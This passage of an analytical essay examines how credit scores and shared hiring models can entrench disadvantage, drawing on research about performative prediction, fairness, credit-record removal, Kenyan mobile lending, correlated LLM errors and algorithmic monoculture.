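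Accuracy here means the chance that a score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. It was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else. Using separate models or giving the smaller group extra weight made no real difference. Scores were more accurate for people with more in their credit files, reaching 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen accounts and 0.72 for those with one or two. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Thin files, past defaults and a lack of variety in types of loan together accounted for about half of the difference in accuracy between groups. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* explains that people with thin files and one or two blemishes were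 especially hard to assess.

The lender's 500 high-risk applicants in group B default at a rate of 40% overall. They might be 300 people with a 10% risk and 200 with an 85% risk, whose files are too thin for the lender to tell them apart. With fuller files, the lender would accept the 300 and earn another $75,000. It would also wrongly refuse only 6% of group B's good payers, down from 61% and lower than the share in group A.

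Or perhaps all 500 really have a 40% risk, because default depends on whose car breaks down next year, and no file would help the lender distinguish them. The two-level score is the same and calibrated in both cases, so a lender cannot tell from calibration whether it is grouping together people it could have told apart.

Blattner and Nelson think both happen. Much of the unexplained half of the accuracy gap was among people who had never defaulted, and a first default may be harder to predict for people with unstable earnings. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow the gap. Still, in a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for others closed up to half the gap in approvals. Nobody has carried out that reform, and the simulation assumes the rest of the market stays the same.

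This need not contradict Bakker and colleagues, whose results imply that a more accurate score would widen the gap. They measured average scores, while Blattner and Nelson simulated approvals. When the lender learns to split the 500, the average risk in group B stays at 30%, but the number of accepted applicants rises from 200 to 500. A group's gain from better information depends on how many of its members that information moves across the cut-off.

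Noise may also explain part of the miscalibration. Every score partly reflects luck, and a person from a low-scoring group who reaches 650 has probably had more good luck than a person from a high-scoring group with the same score. The first person is therefore more likely to default later. In simulations by Blattner and Nelson, noise alone made default rates differ between groups at the same score. A lender that treats the gap at 650 as proof of a badly built model may therefore spend money fixing the wrong problem.

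Sending doubtful cases to a person can also disadvantage some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if a lender has staff review applications whenever the model is unsure, groups with patchy records will wait longer and face more questions.

### Who gains from better models and better data

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional formulas with machine learning on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the new models, and in a simple model of the credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between groups and within them. Most of this came from the models' flexibility, and less from their inferring which group a borrower belonged to. For example, a traditional formula might count an extra 1,000 dollars of debt the same for everybody,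 while a flexible one can learn that it raises risk more for people with low incomes. The flexible formula's predictions are more accurate, but they lead to higher interest rates for low-income borrowers with that debt.

These methods are old now, but any model that finds finer differences could work the same way. Such models do not necessarily reduce lending. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes mortgage research in which machine learning expanded credit overall but widened the gap in interest rates between racial groups. Fourcade and Healy described the same pattern in credit scoring.

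People whom lenders used to refuse have the most to gain from better data. A lender that knew only an applicant's group would refuse everyone in group B. With even the crude two-level score, it would approve 200 of them, though it would refuse 100 people from group A. More information therefore tends to help a group whose average risk is above the cut-off, which fits the Federal Reserve's conclusion that scoring raised approvals.

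The case for new data is stronger where few people have a credit file. In Kenya, lenders use records of mobile-money payments and airtime purchases to score people whom credit bureaus cover poorly or not at all. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite a study of a phone company in Rwanda in which airtime top-ups alone predicted repayment about as well as far more intrusive data. Such results show that lenders can score people without a borrowing history, but not how many of those people got loans or at what price.

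Bakker and colleagues found that 91% of people in the United States have a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race or class. Black 30-year-olds averaged 10 accounts and White 30-year-olds 11. These figures make thin files look less important than they do among mortgage applicants. Bakker and colleagues suggest that minority borrowers' thin files may result from missed payments in early adulthood, which made later credit harder to get. If so, adding rent or phone payments to the files would help people who had paid those bills, but it would also reveal other people's missed payments.

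### Correct predictions of unequal circumstances

Missed payments are the main reason for the gaps in scores. At age 30, 73% of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill or debt in the previous four years, compared with 36% of White people. Bakker and colleagues estimate that late payments account for about 65% of the gap in scores between the two groups. About another 12% is associated with being added to someone else's credit card, usually a parent's. The age and type of people's first accounts explain almost none of the gap. Most of the debts are not loans, and the most common are phone, television, gas and electricity bills that have gone to debt collectors. People with any debt of this kind owe about $984 on average.

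In the invented case, households in group B default because they have no savings, but a lack of money explains less of the real gap than one might expect. Someone one percentile higher in the income ranking is 0.35 percentage points less likely to fall behind. Black and White people are about 16 percentiles apart, so income accounts for roughly 5.5 points of a 37-point gap in repayment. Using detailed records of income, income volatility and wealth, Bakker and colleagues can explain at most 10% to 35% of the gaps by race, class and home town. Similar gaps remain among people who earn more than $300,000 every year. They call the 10% to 35% range an upper limit because people with high incomes probably have other advantages that help them pay. However, errors in the wealth data would make the estimate too low, and a survey may not capture how much cash a household can get in the week its car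 breaks down.

Childhood explains more. The researchers compared children whose families had moved between counties at different ages. The longer a child had lived in a place where people paid their bills, the more likely that child was to pay as an adult. The researchers estimate that this exposure accounts for at least 52% of the differences between home towns. Very little of the effect came from higher earnings. A parent's credit score explains about a third of the gaps by race, class and home town. The economist Nathaniel Hendren, one of the researchers, says in the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that the differences in adult credit "have their roots in childhood". The reason is unclear. Knowledge of interest and inflation does not explain it, and the researchers say the idea that children pick up local habits of handling money is still only suggestive.

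Premise 3 therefore holds up well for American credit, provided that "advantages" includes parents and home towns as well as money. A lender that ranks people accurately by risk will rank them partly by where and to whom they were born. Better models can correct wrong predictions, as far as the law lets developers use the necessary facts, and fuller records can remove some of the noise, but neither changes who falls behind on the electricity bill at 24. To change the ranking without changing people's circumstances, the lender would have to rank by something other than risk.

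All these tests compare a person's score with what the person did afterwards, so a missed payment that a low score helped to cause would count as evidence that the score was right. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring the effect to later research.

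## Whether a score changes the life of the person scored

Suppose a household with 250 dollars a month to spare borrows 10,000 dollars over five years. At 8% interest, the loan costs about 203 dollars a month, and the household repays it. At 24%, the loan costs about 288 dollars a month, which is 38 dollars more than the household can spare, and it defaults. If the lender charged 24% because its model rated the household as a high risk, the default makes the rating look correct.

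The monthly payment on a loan of $L$ dollars over $n$ months, at a monthly interest rate of $i$, is

$$M = \frac{L\,i}{1-(1+i)^{-n}}.$$

By this formula, the household can afford any annual rate up to about 17%. The rate makes no difference to a household with 350 dollars to spare, which would repay at either rate, or to one with 150 dollars, which would default at either. Only households with between 203 and 288 dollars to spare default because of the higher rate, so the size of the effect depends on how many borrowers are in that range. The lender can't learn that number from its records, because each household gets only one rate. It would have to charge randomly chosen rates to people with the same score.

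Premise 4 of the argument, that being ranked changes people's later resources and records, depends on effects like this one.

### Predictions that help to cause their outcomes

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction *performative* if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source whatever model the developer chooses, but in performative prediction the data depend on the model. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the data that result from using the model with those settings, and $\ell$ for the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a case $Z$.

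"The best model" can now mean two things. A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *optimal* if it does better on its own data than any other model would do on theirs:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

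Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which can stand in for a loan. Suppose $X=1$ for applicants with weak files and $X=-1$ for those with strong ones. The model predicts a default risk of $\frac12+\theta X$, and the actual risk is $\frac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\varepsilon$ is how strongly predictions affect outcomes. Setting $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$ gives far more defaults than any real lender would accept, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

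If the lender predicts 50% for everybody, 70% of borrowers with weak files and 30% of those with strong files default. The lender trains a model on these results, predicts 70% and 30%, sets its prices accordingly, and gets 74% and 26%. After a few rounds of retraining, the predictions settle at 75% and 25%, where $\theta=\mu/(1-\varepsilon)=0.25$ and they match the outcomes exactly. This model is stable and would pass any test of calibration, although the lender's own pricing caused 5 of the 75 percentage points.

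The optimal model has $\theta=\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)=1/3$. It predicts 83% and 17%, but the outcomes are 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. A developer who picked the model with the smallest error on the outcomes it produces would therefore pick one that exaggerates the difference between weak and strong files and widens the gap between the two kinds of borrower. A lender that measured results in dollars rather than accuracy might do better by charging borrowers with weak files less.

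Lenders retrain their models anyway as the data drift, and a large Kenyan bank studied by Mwesigwa and colleagues does so monthly for some of its models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves and $\beta$ how abruptly its slope can change. After each round, the distance to the stable model is then at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times what it was before. In the coin example, four fifths of the remaining distance disappears each time. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A forecast of a traffic jam can empty the road, which leads to a forecast of clear roads, which fills it again.

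The household from the opening example breaks the condition because it switches from repaying to defaulting at an interest rate of about 17%. If a lender charges households like it 8%, they repay, which is good evidence for next year's model to recommend 8% again. If the lender charges them 24%, they default, which is equally good evidence for recommending 24%. Both rates are stable, and which one these households get depends on how the lender first rated them, so this is the case in the theory closest to entrenchment.

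Recent work has made stable models easier to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that an institution can achieve stability by choosing at random among several models, however the data change in response. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of models an institution has to try before reaching stability. But stability is defined from the lender's point of view. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes it as an equilibrium in which the decision-maker has no incentive to switch models. Borrowers who default at 24% may still have good reason to want a different model.

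### When approving more loans does harm

One might conclude that lenders should approve more people. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that this can backfire. In their model, a borrower's score rises after a repaid loan, falls after a default and stays the same after a refusal. In their simulation, the changes are +75 and −150 points. A loan to someone with default risk $p$ therefore changes that person's score, on average, by

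$$75(1-p)-150p = 75-225p,$$

which is positive if the risk is below one third. The lender with 1,400 applicants breaks even at a risk of 20%. So it refuses people with risks between 20% and 33%, whose scores would on average have risen if it had lent to them. Above 33%, a loan lowers the average borrower's score.

In the previous section's example, the lender sorted applicants into a low-risk level, where 5% default, and a high-risk level, where 40% do.

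| Whom the lender accepts | Change in group A's average score | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only low-risk applicants | +54.6 | +18.2 |
| Everyone | +52.5 | +7.5 |
| Low-risk applicants, plus 300 in group B whom fuller files show to be safe | +54.6 | +40.7 |

Accepting everyone helps group B less than refusing its high-risk applicants does. If 45% of those applicants defaulted, accepting everyone would leave group B's average score about where it started, and if 50% defaulted, it would lower the average by about 9 points. Better information is the option that helps group B most. Even so, group A gains more than group B in every row, so the gap widens while both groups' scores rise.

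Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-seeking lender never lowers a group's average score as long as it is stricter than the borrowers' own break-even point. Either of two fairness rules, approving the same share of each group or the same share of those in each group who would repay, can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. When they tested the rules on the Federal Reserve's 2003 credit scores, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers if the lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not if it lost ten times as much and so approved fewer people to begin with.

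The +75 and −150 are assumptions, and so is the idea that a refusal does no harm. Liu and colleagues note that an unsuccessful application can lower a score slightly, and a refused household may go to a payday lender instead. The model also leaves out prices. Charging risky borrowers more would push some of them into default, so fewer loans would benefit the borrower. Nor does a score measure everything a loan does for a family. A family might lose 150 points by defaulting on a car loan and still be better off because the car got someone to work for two years.

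Lending slightly below the cut-off can also benefit the lender over time. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends Liu and colleagues' model to a second round of decisions. A loan to an applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the applicant repays, the lender has a safer customer next time, and if not, it can refuse the next application. So a lender that counts only gains and losses on its loans does better by approving slightly more people than first-round profit alone would justify, provided that repayment improves people's prospects. A manager at a Nairobi bank described much the same calculation to Mwesigwa and colleagues. The manager said that 20% to 30% of new mass-market customers don't pay, but those who do tend to keep paying and become repeat customers.

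Valdrighi and colleagues find that a lender can gain from a borrower's default if it counts prediction errors on everyone, including the people it refuses. As with the coin, the lender's performance improves because the default worsens the borrower's prospects, which makes a later refusal more likely to be correct. So if the error rate falls after a lender widens access to credit, that is not evidence that the new borrowers are doing well.

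### When bad marks come off the record

To measure how a score affects a person's life, researchers need to compare people whose credit records differ even though their past behavior was the same. Rules about how long bad marks stay on file can make such comparisons possible.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018), Bos, Breza and Liberman used a natural experiment in Sweden to compare people whose negative credit records remained visible for different lengths of time. One additional year of negative information reduced employment by 3 percentage points and wages by $1,000. Credit also fell, but only by a quarter as much as earnings. Self-employment rose and mobility fell. They also found signs that the harm fell on the most creditworthy past defaulters, presumably because a bad mark makes someone who has recovered look the same as someone who hasn't.

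American evidence, however, suggests that a better credit score has little effect on employment. US credit reports carry a flag for personal bankruptcy, which is removed after seven years for people who filed under Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code and after ten for Chapter 7 filers. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, compared how the two groups fared over time, so that any general change in the economy would affect both. When the Chapter 13 flag was removed, credit scores jumped and people borrowed substantially more on credit cards and mortgages, but their employment and earnings hardly changed. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the study used data on several hundred thousand people between 2002 and 2011 and tracked them for three years after the flag was removed.

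*Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals* (Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney, 2017) found the same effect on borrowing for a wider range of bad marks. It followed 246,000 people who had marks for bankruptcies or written-off debts removed from their credit reports between 2004 and 2013. Their scores rose, and they then held more credit cards, with higher limits and larger balances.

One possible explanation for why a bad record would keep people out of jobs in Sweden but not in the United States comes from Dobbie and colleagues. They point out that lenders rely mainly on credit reports, whereas employers have many other ways to screen applicants, such as reading a CV, calling a former boss and holding an interview. In a version of the study for the New York Fed, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Dobbie and colleagues add that among people with similar basic characteristics, a hidden bankruptcy flag strongly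 predicts trouble with credit but does not predict how people do at work. An employer therefore loses nothing by ignoring the flag.

This explains the American result better than the Swedish one. In Sweden, earnings fell by four times as much as credit did, so a shortage of loans is unlikely to be the main cause. Employers acting on the records seem a more likely cause, and some American states have banned employers' credit checks because of the same worry. The two studies also cover different points in people's lives. In the American study, the bankruptcy flag came off after seven years, by which time many of these people had probably found work in spite of it. Clearing the record does little for someone who isn't looking for a job, so it might have done more in the second year.

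Deleting many people's records at once, as Chile did with default records in 2012, also affects people who had nothing to delete, so a large gain from removing one person's flag does not show that a country's borrowers would gain from removing everyone's. Suppose the invented lender lost the information that separates low-risk applicants from high-risk ones. It would face 1,400 people with an average default risk of 20%, which is its break-even point. If it lent to all of them at the standard price, 600 people whom it used to refuse would get loans, but it would lose its expected profit of 300,000 dollars. To earn that money back, it would have to charge 268 dollars more to each of the 1,120 people who repay. They would include the good payers among the 200 people in group B whom it used to accept at the standard price.

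### How borrowers in Kenya adapt to the model

So far, scores have changed people's lives through prices, refusals and old records. In Kenya, people have also begun to adjust their behaviour to the models. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite World Bank figures showing that 32% of Kenyan adults borrow from mobile-money providers, mostly in small amounts. Lenders face accusations of charging more than 100% a year.

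Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that to make credit scoring work, developers make models "safe for worlds" by adapting them to local conditions, and also make worlds "safe for models" by getting people to behave in ways a model can interpret. One startup assigns an ID to each borrower's phone and treats a phone as suspicious if, for example, people have used it for 20 loan applications in ten days under four different numbers. That may well be fraud, but sharing a phone is common in rural areas and among poorer people in the cities, whom these lenders say they want to include. A villager who lends a phone to a neighbour may look like a worse risk as a result, and people who learn this have a reason to stop sharing.

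Other borrowers try to look better to the lender. At a large bank, customers noticed that using their accounts more often raised their credit limits, so the bank capped how far such activity could raise them. The model had changed the borrowers' data but perhaps not their ability to repay. In the opening example, the price changed whether the household repaid, though nobody tried to impress the lender. Retraining can correct for the first kind of change, because account activity will stop predicting repayment once everyone inflates it. In the second case, retraining reinforces a prediction that the model's own prices helped to make true.

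A borrower's bad record can even pass to the next owner of their phone number. Kenyan phone companies reassign numbers after a period of disuse, and many lenders identify borrowers by number, so someone who buys a SIM card with a defaulter's old number can end up on a credit bureau's blacklist. By 2020, the bureaus had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people, about 15% of whom owed less than two dollars. A listing lasts seven years, according to a senior official.

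People repay partly because they could be listed if they don't, so models that predict repayment are partly predicting the effect of that threat. When the Kenyan government started a digital loan scheme, the Hustler Fund, in 2022, the president announced that it would not report defaulters to the bureaus. A human rights group later put the fund's default rate at 68%, while a telecoms manager estimated that borrowers repay about 60% of mobile loans across the industry. But the fund also ignored warning signs such as gambling and lent to people whom other lenders had turned away, so the missing threat explains only some of the difference, and perhaps not much.

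Mwesigwa and colleagues learned most of this from interviews with 30 people who build, sell, use or regulate credit scoring. Interviews like these are a good way to find out what developers count as suspicious, but they don't show how many people have stopped sharing phones or what happened to those on the blacklist.

### A penalty that ends and a rank that lasts

A period of expensive credit is not enough on its own to entrench a rank. Let $d_0$ be the amount by which some event lowers a person's score, and let $k$ be the share of the remaining gap that carries over to the following year, because a low score means higher prices, and higher prices mean more missed payments. After $t$ years, the person is still behind by

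$$d_t = k^t d_0.$$

A fall of 100 points shrinks to about 3 points after five years if $k=0.5$, and to about 35 points after ten years if $k=0.9$. If $k=1$, it never shrinks. The household with two stable prices is an example of $k=1$, since nothing in the lender's data would ever lead the lender to offer 8%.

Bakker and colleagues found that American scores persist, but their figures alone don't give $k$, because people's circumstances persist too. Someone with an unstable income at 25 may still have one at 37, whatever lenders do.

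The studies of deleted records isolate the effect of the record itself, and so far they have mostly found a penalty that lasts as long as the record does. In the American study, access to credit recovered once the flag was removed from a person's record. But seven to ten years is a long time to go without a mortgage, and a family that buys a house at 45 instead of 37 may never make up the difference in wealth. Earnings hardly changed, which counts against a loop running through employment. The employment losses in the Swedish study are more worrying, because being out of work makes it harder to pay bills and to find the next job. Neither study measured the loop from the opening example, in which a higher price for the same loan causes the default.

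Researchers could use the American rules to test directly whether the penalty lasts after the flag is removed. For three years, people who filed under Chapter 7 still have a flag on their records while those who filed under Chapter 13 do not, and after that neither group has one. If the Chapter 7 filers are still behind in savings or home ownership five years later, the flag did them lasting damage, and if they have caught up, the damage was temporary. The study followed people for three years, so it ended at about the point where this comparison could begin.

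## What happens when many institutions use the same score or model

Premise 5 of the argument is that many institutions rank people in much the same way. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the lenders decide independently, the share of applicants whom all ten refuse is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same scoring system with the same cut-off, they refuse the same people, and one applicant in five gets no loan. Each lender refuses 20% either way, so nobody who sees only one lender's figures can tell the two situations apart.

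Real lenders would fall somewhere in between even if they shared no software. Suppose one applicant in ten has no income, and no lender would accept them. To refuse 20% overall, each lender must also refuse about 11% of the rest. Even if the lenders decide independently about the rest, all ten will still refuse the 10% of applicants with no income.

Software can increase this overlap when one score spreads from its original market into others, or when many firms in one market build on the same few AI models.

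### One score in several markets

Fourcade and Healy describe credit scores spreading from lending into insurance, real estate and employment, so that a disadvantage in one market adds to disadvantages in the others. *Finding a Place to Live in an Ordinal Society* (Burrows, 2025) describes something similar in renting. British letting agents often want to see an applicant's bank transactions. The Australian platform Snug gives renters a "Match Score", which according to Burrows tends to be lower for freelancers and people on welfare. American screening tools combine credit data with eviction histories and sometimes social media profiles. Burrows's examples of individual renters are illustrative vignettes, and the essay doesn't measure how many people lose a home this way.

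The divorced builder with a score of 620 might pay more for a car loan, pay more to insure the car and then lose a flat. All three outcomes go back to one divorce, though they look like separate judgments. The spread of a score to a new market matters more when that market relies on it heavily, and American employers seem to rely on bankruptcy flags much less than lenders do.

A law that bars insurers from using credit scores does not help a job seeker whom ten employers screen with the same model. Lenders that each buy a different model could still refuse the same people if every model relies mostly on the same credit score.

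### Measuring the overlap

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term *outcome homogenization* for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the observed rate of such failures by the rate that independent decisions would produce. If lender $i$ refuses a share $f_i$ of applicants, then

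$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ lenders refuse})}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}.$$

$H=1$ when decisions are independent. It is almost two million for the ten lenders with a shared system but only 5 for two such lenders, so it is hard to compare between markets of different sizes. $H$ also doesn't identify the cause of a high value. In the example with applicants who have no income, it is about a million although the lenders share nothing.

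Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested whether sharing components raises the measure. Sharing training data reliably raised it on three standard datasets. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a final layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the whole model. How often two employers who start from the same model disagree may therefore depend on how they adapt it.

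### Three million job applicants

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. The data cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics trained its models on the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing the job, and recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers usually rejected the others without a person considering them.

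Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. If every position had rejected 42% of applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of that gap may arise because people who get a job early stop applying and never reach ten applications. A simulation avoids this problem by running the applicants through models for positions they never applied to. Every applicant would have got a recommendation from at least one model. But applicants would need to send 25 applications for the share rejected everywhere to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

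Part of the overlap arises because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Pymetrics also stored the results of twelve of its games and reused them for 330 days, so an applicant who played badly once kept the same results for most of a year.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was very close to what it would be if the firms had decided independently. This result probably makes the older way of hiring look better than it was. Such experiments use invented applicants who tend to be similar apart from details such as their names, so employers have fewer reasons to reject the same people.

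### Do different language models disagree?

Employers that buy from different AI companies may get less variety than they expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On a test with four possible answers per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

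They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market of 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. If all the firms shared a single model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Using a variety of models therefore left out far fewer applicants than sharing one, but still many more than independent decisions would. Some of the résumés left out may have been poor fits for any firm.

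In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of training at which the agreement arises. They had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model both as a base model, trained only to predict text, and as a finished model, trained further to make it useful. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% for the finished ones. For the finished models, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's race, sex and age, mainly because most models were less likely to pick people over 45 after the further training.

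The age bias looks like a malfunction, but most of the new agreement apparently comes from models working as intended. The finished models were better at matching skills and degrees to the job, and Bone and colleagues think this is probably why their choices converged. Better models may therefore not make exclusion rarer. If ten employers want the same skills and their models select for them accurately, they will reject many of the same people.

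Models also make similar choices in matters of taste. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), people and models each picked 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document. Two readers shared about 4.1 choices and two models about 8.7, compared with 2.8 expected by chance. The agreement held between models from different companies and countries. A model that reads cover letters also has to decide which sentences matter, although this study didn't test applicant sorting.

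### When one agency's label becomes another's evidence

Institutions can also agree about a person because one relies on another's assessment. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, imagine a welfare state in which AI agents check claims, pay benefits and look for fraud. One agent labels a claimant "high risk" and passes on the label without the data behind it. Other agents treat the label as a fact about the person, and the warnings they issue as a result seem to confirm it.

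An agency can overestimate the chance that someone committed fraud if it counts a copied flag as new evidence. Suppose 5% of claimants commit fraud, and one agency's model flags 40% of them and 10% of honest claimants. A flagged claimant then has a 17% chance of having committed fraud. If a second agency copies the flag, a third agency that mistakes the two flags for independent findings would put the chance at 46%, although the second flag adds no information about the claimant.

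The chain of agents is hypothetical. Darius and colleagues call their analysis prospective and know of no welfare system that uses interacting agents of this kind. They do point to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. The government used it only in poor neighbourhoods, its risk indicators could go to other agencies such as the tax authorities, and the people concerned were not told. SyRI is a precedent for agencies sharing labels, but it does not establish that agents would then form a consensus and cut people off from support.

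### Why firms might converge on one tool and regret it

Even the firms may be worse off when they use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines *algorithmic monoculture* as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each firm can rank applicants with its own recruiters or with a more accurate tool that its rival can also use.

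An example with three applicants, two good and one bad, shows what can happen. Suppose a firm's recruiters rank the bad applicant first 20% of the time, second 40% and last 40%. The tool never ranks the bad applicant first, but ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45%. Neither method can tell the two good applicants apart. The chance that a firm hires the bad applicant is then:

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the tool |
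|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the tool | 11% | 27.5% |

A firm does better with the tool whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 27.5% chance of hiring the bad applicant, compared with 26% if they had used separate recruiters. The risk is higher because the firm that hires second must take the second name on the same list, and that name is the bad applicant 55% of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm would get a fresh opinion.

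Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate tool has this effect if two conditions hold. A firm's first choice must be better on average than its second even when the rival's first choice is someone else, and a firm must do better when the rival that picks before it is less accurate. The tool also can't be too accurate, since a nearly perfect one would help both firms.

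The loss in the example is small, and later work suggests that such losses usually are. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. But these results measure the total quality of the people hired, not what happens to the person who isn't. In the example, exactly one person goes unhired whatever the firms use.

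### If the number of places is fixed

The best reply to worries about shared systems rests on that last fact. Hedden and Raghavan (the same Raghavan) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. On their view, comparing one in ten million with one in five is unfair, because the independent lenders make more loans. If the ten lenders together had money for only 80% of applicants, independent lenders would each have to refuse about 85% of them, and one in five would still get no loan, since $0.85^{10}$ is about 0.2.

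Applicants may even gain when firms share a model. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, people who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all firms used one model, because a candidate who appealed to one firm had offers from many. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. A shared model may therefore put people who have little time to apply at less of a disadvantage.

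Hedden and Raghavan think lending is roughly like hiring, because creditors have a fixed amount of money to lend. I find this less convincing. The lender in the earlier examples accepts anyone whose risk is below 20%, and if more such people applied, it would presumably raise more money. When all ten lenders make the same mistake about a safe borrower, the loan may not be made at all. Still, independent lenders would not keep refusing only 20% each. Someone whom nine lenders have turned down is probably a bad risk, so a sensible tenth lender would tighten its standards to avoid lending to the others' rejects. Sharing a score or model therefore probably does much less harm than the opening calculation suggests, but the studies above measured hiring, so they don't show how much less.

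Entrenchment also depends on whether the same people are rejected every year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee that different people are rejected. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire C and A, and B is again left without a job. This is a fair point about jobs, but Bakker and colleagues found that American credit scores change slowly. If every lender relies on such a score, mostly the same people will remain at the bottom for a long time.

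### When an arbitrary rule covers a whole market

Among the critics whom Hedden and Raghavan answer are Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, who warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans". Creel and Hellman start from a surprising concession. An employer who rejects everyone from a particular college for no good reason is being foolish, but doesn't thereby wrong the applicants, because nobody owes strangers a duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting people for their race is wrong for other reasons.)

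But when the same rule governs a whole market, the graduates of that college can't find work anywhere. Shutting people out of something as important as employment or credit needs a justification, and there is none for an arbitrary rule, which doesn't even help the employers. Machine learning makes this a practical worry, because a model can pick up accidental patterns in its training data and then apply them to everybody.

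The argument is harder to apply to a consistent and accurate system. Suppose ten lenders share the earlier two-level score and all refuse the same 600 high-risk applicants, of whom 40% would default. The score is calibrated, and each of these loans would lose 500 dollars on average, so the rule isn't arbitrary. Creel and Hellman allow that even a rational rule may lack sufficient justification if the exclusion is severe enough, because the rule is rational only in that it serves the company. But this objection no longer depends on arbitrariness. It is that 600 people can't get credit, 360 of whom would have repaid it, and it would apply just as well to ten separate models that had the same accuracy and refused the same applicants. For a faithful model, then, the argument depends on how much access to credit society owes people, and sharing the software matters only to the extent that it makes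 the exclusion more complete.

### What variety and chance would cost

Creel and Hellman propose randomness as a remedy. Several models can be equally accurate overall while making mistakes about different people, so a firm could keep a set of them and pick one at random for each decision. A good applicant whom one model misjudges would then get through at some firms. If the models are equally accurate, the firms lose no accuracy by doing this.

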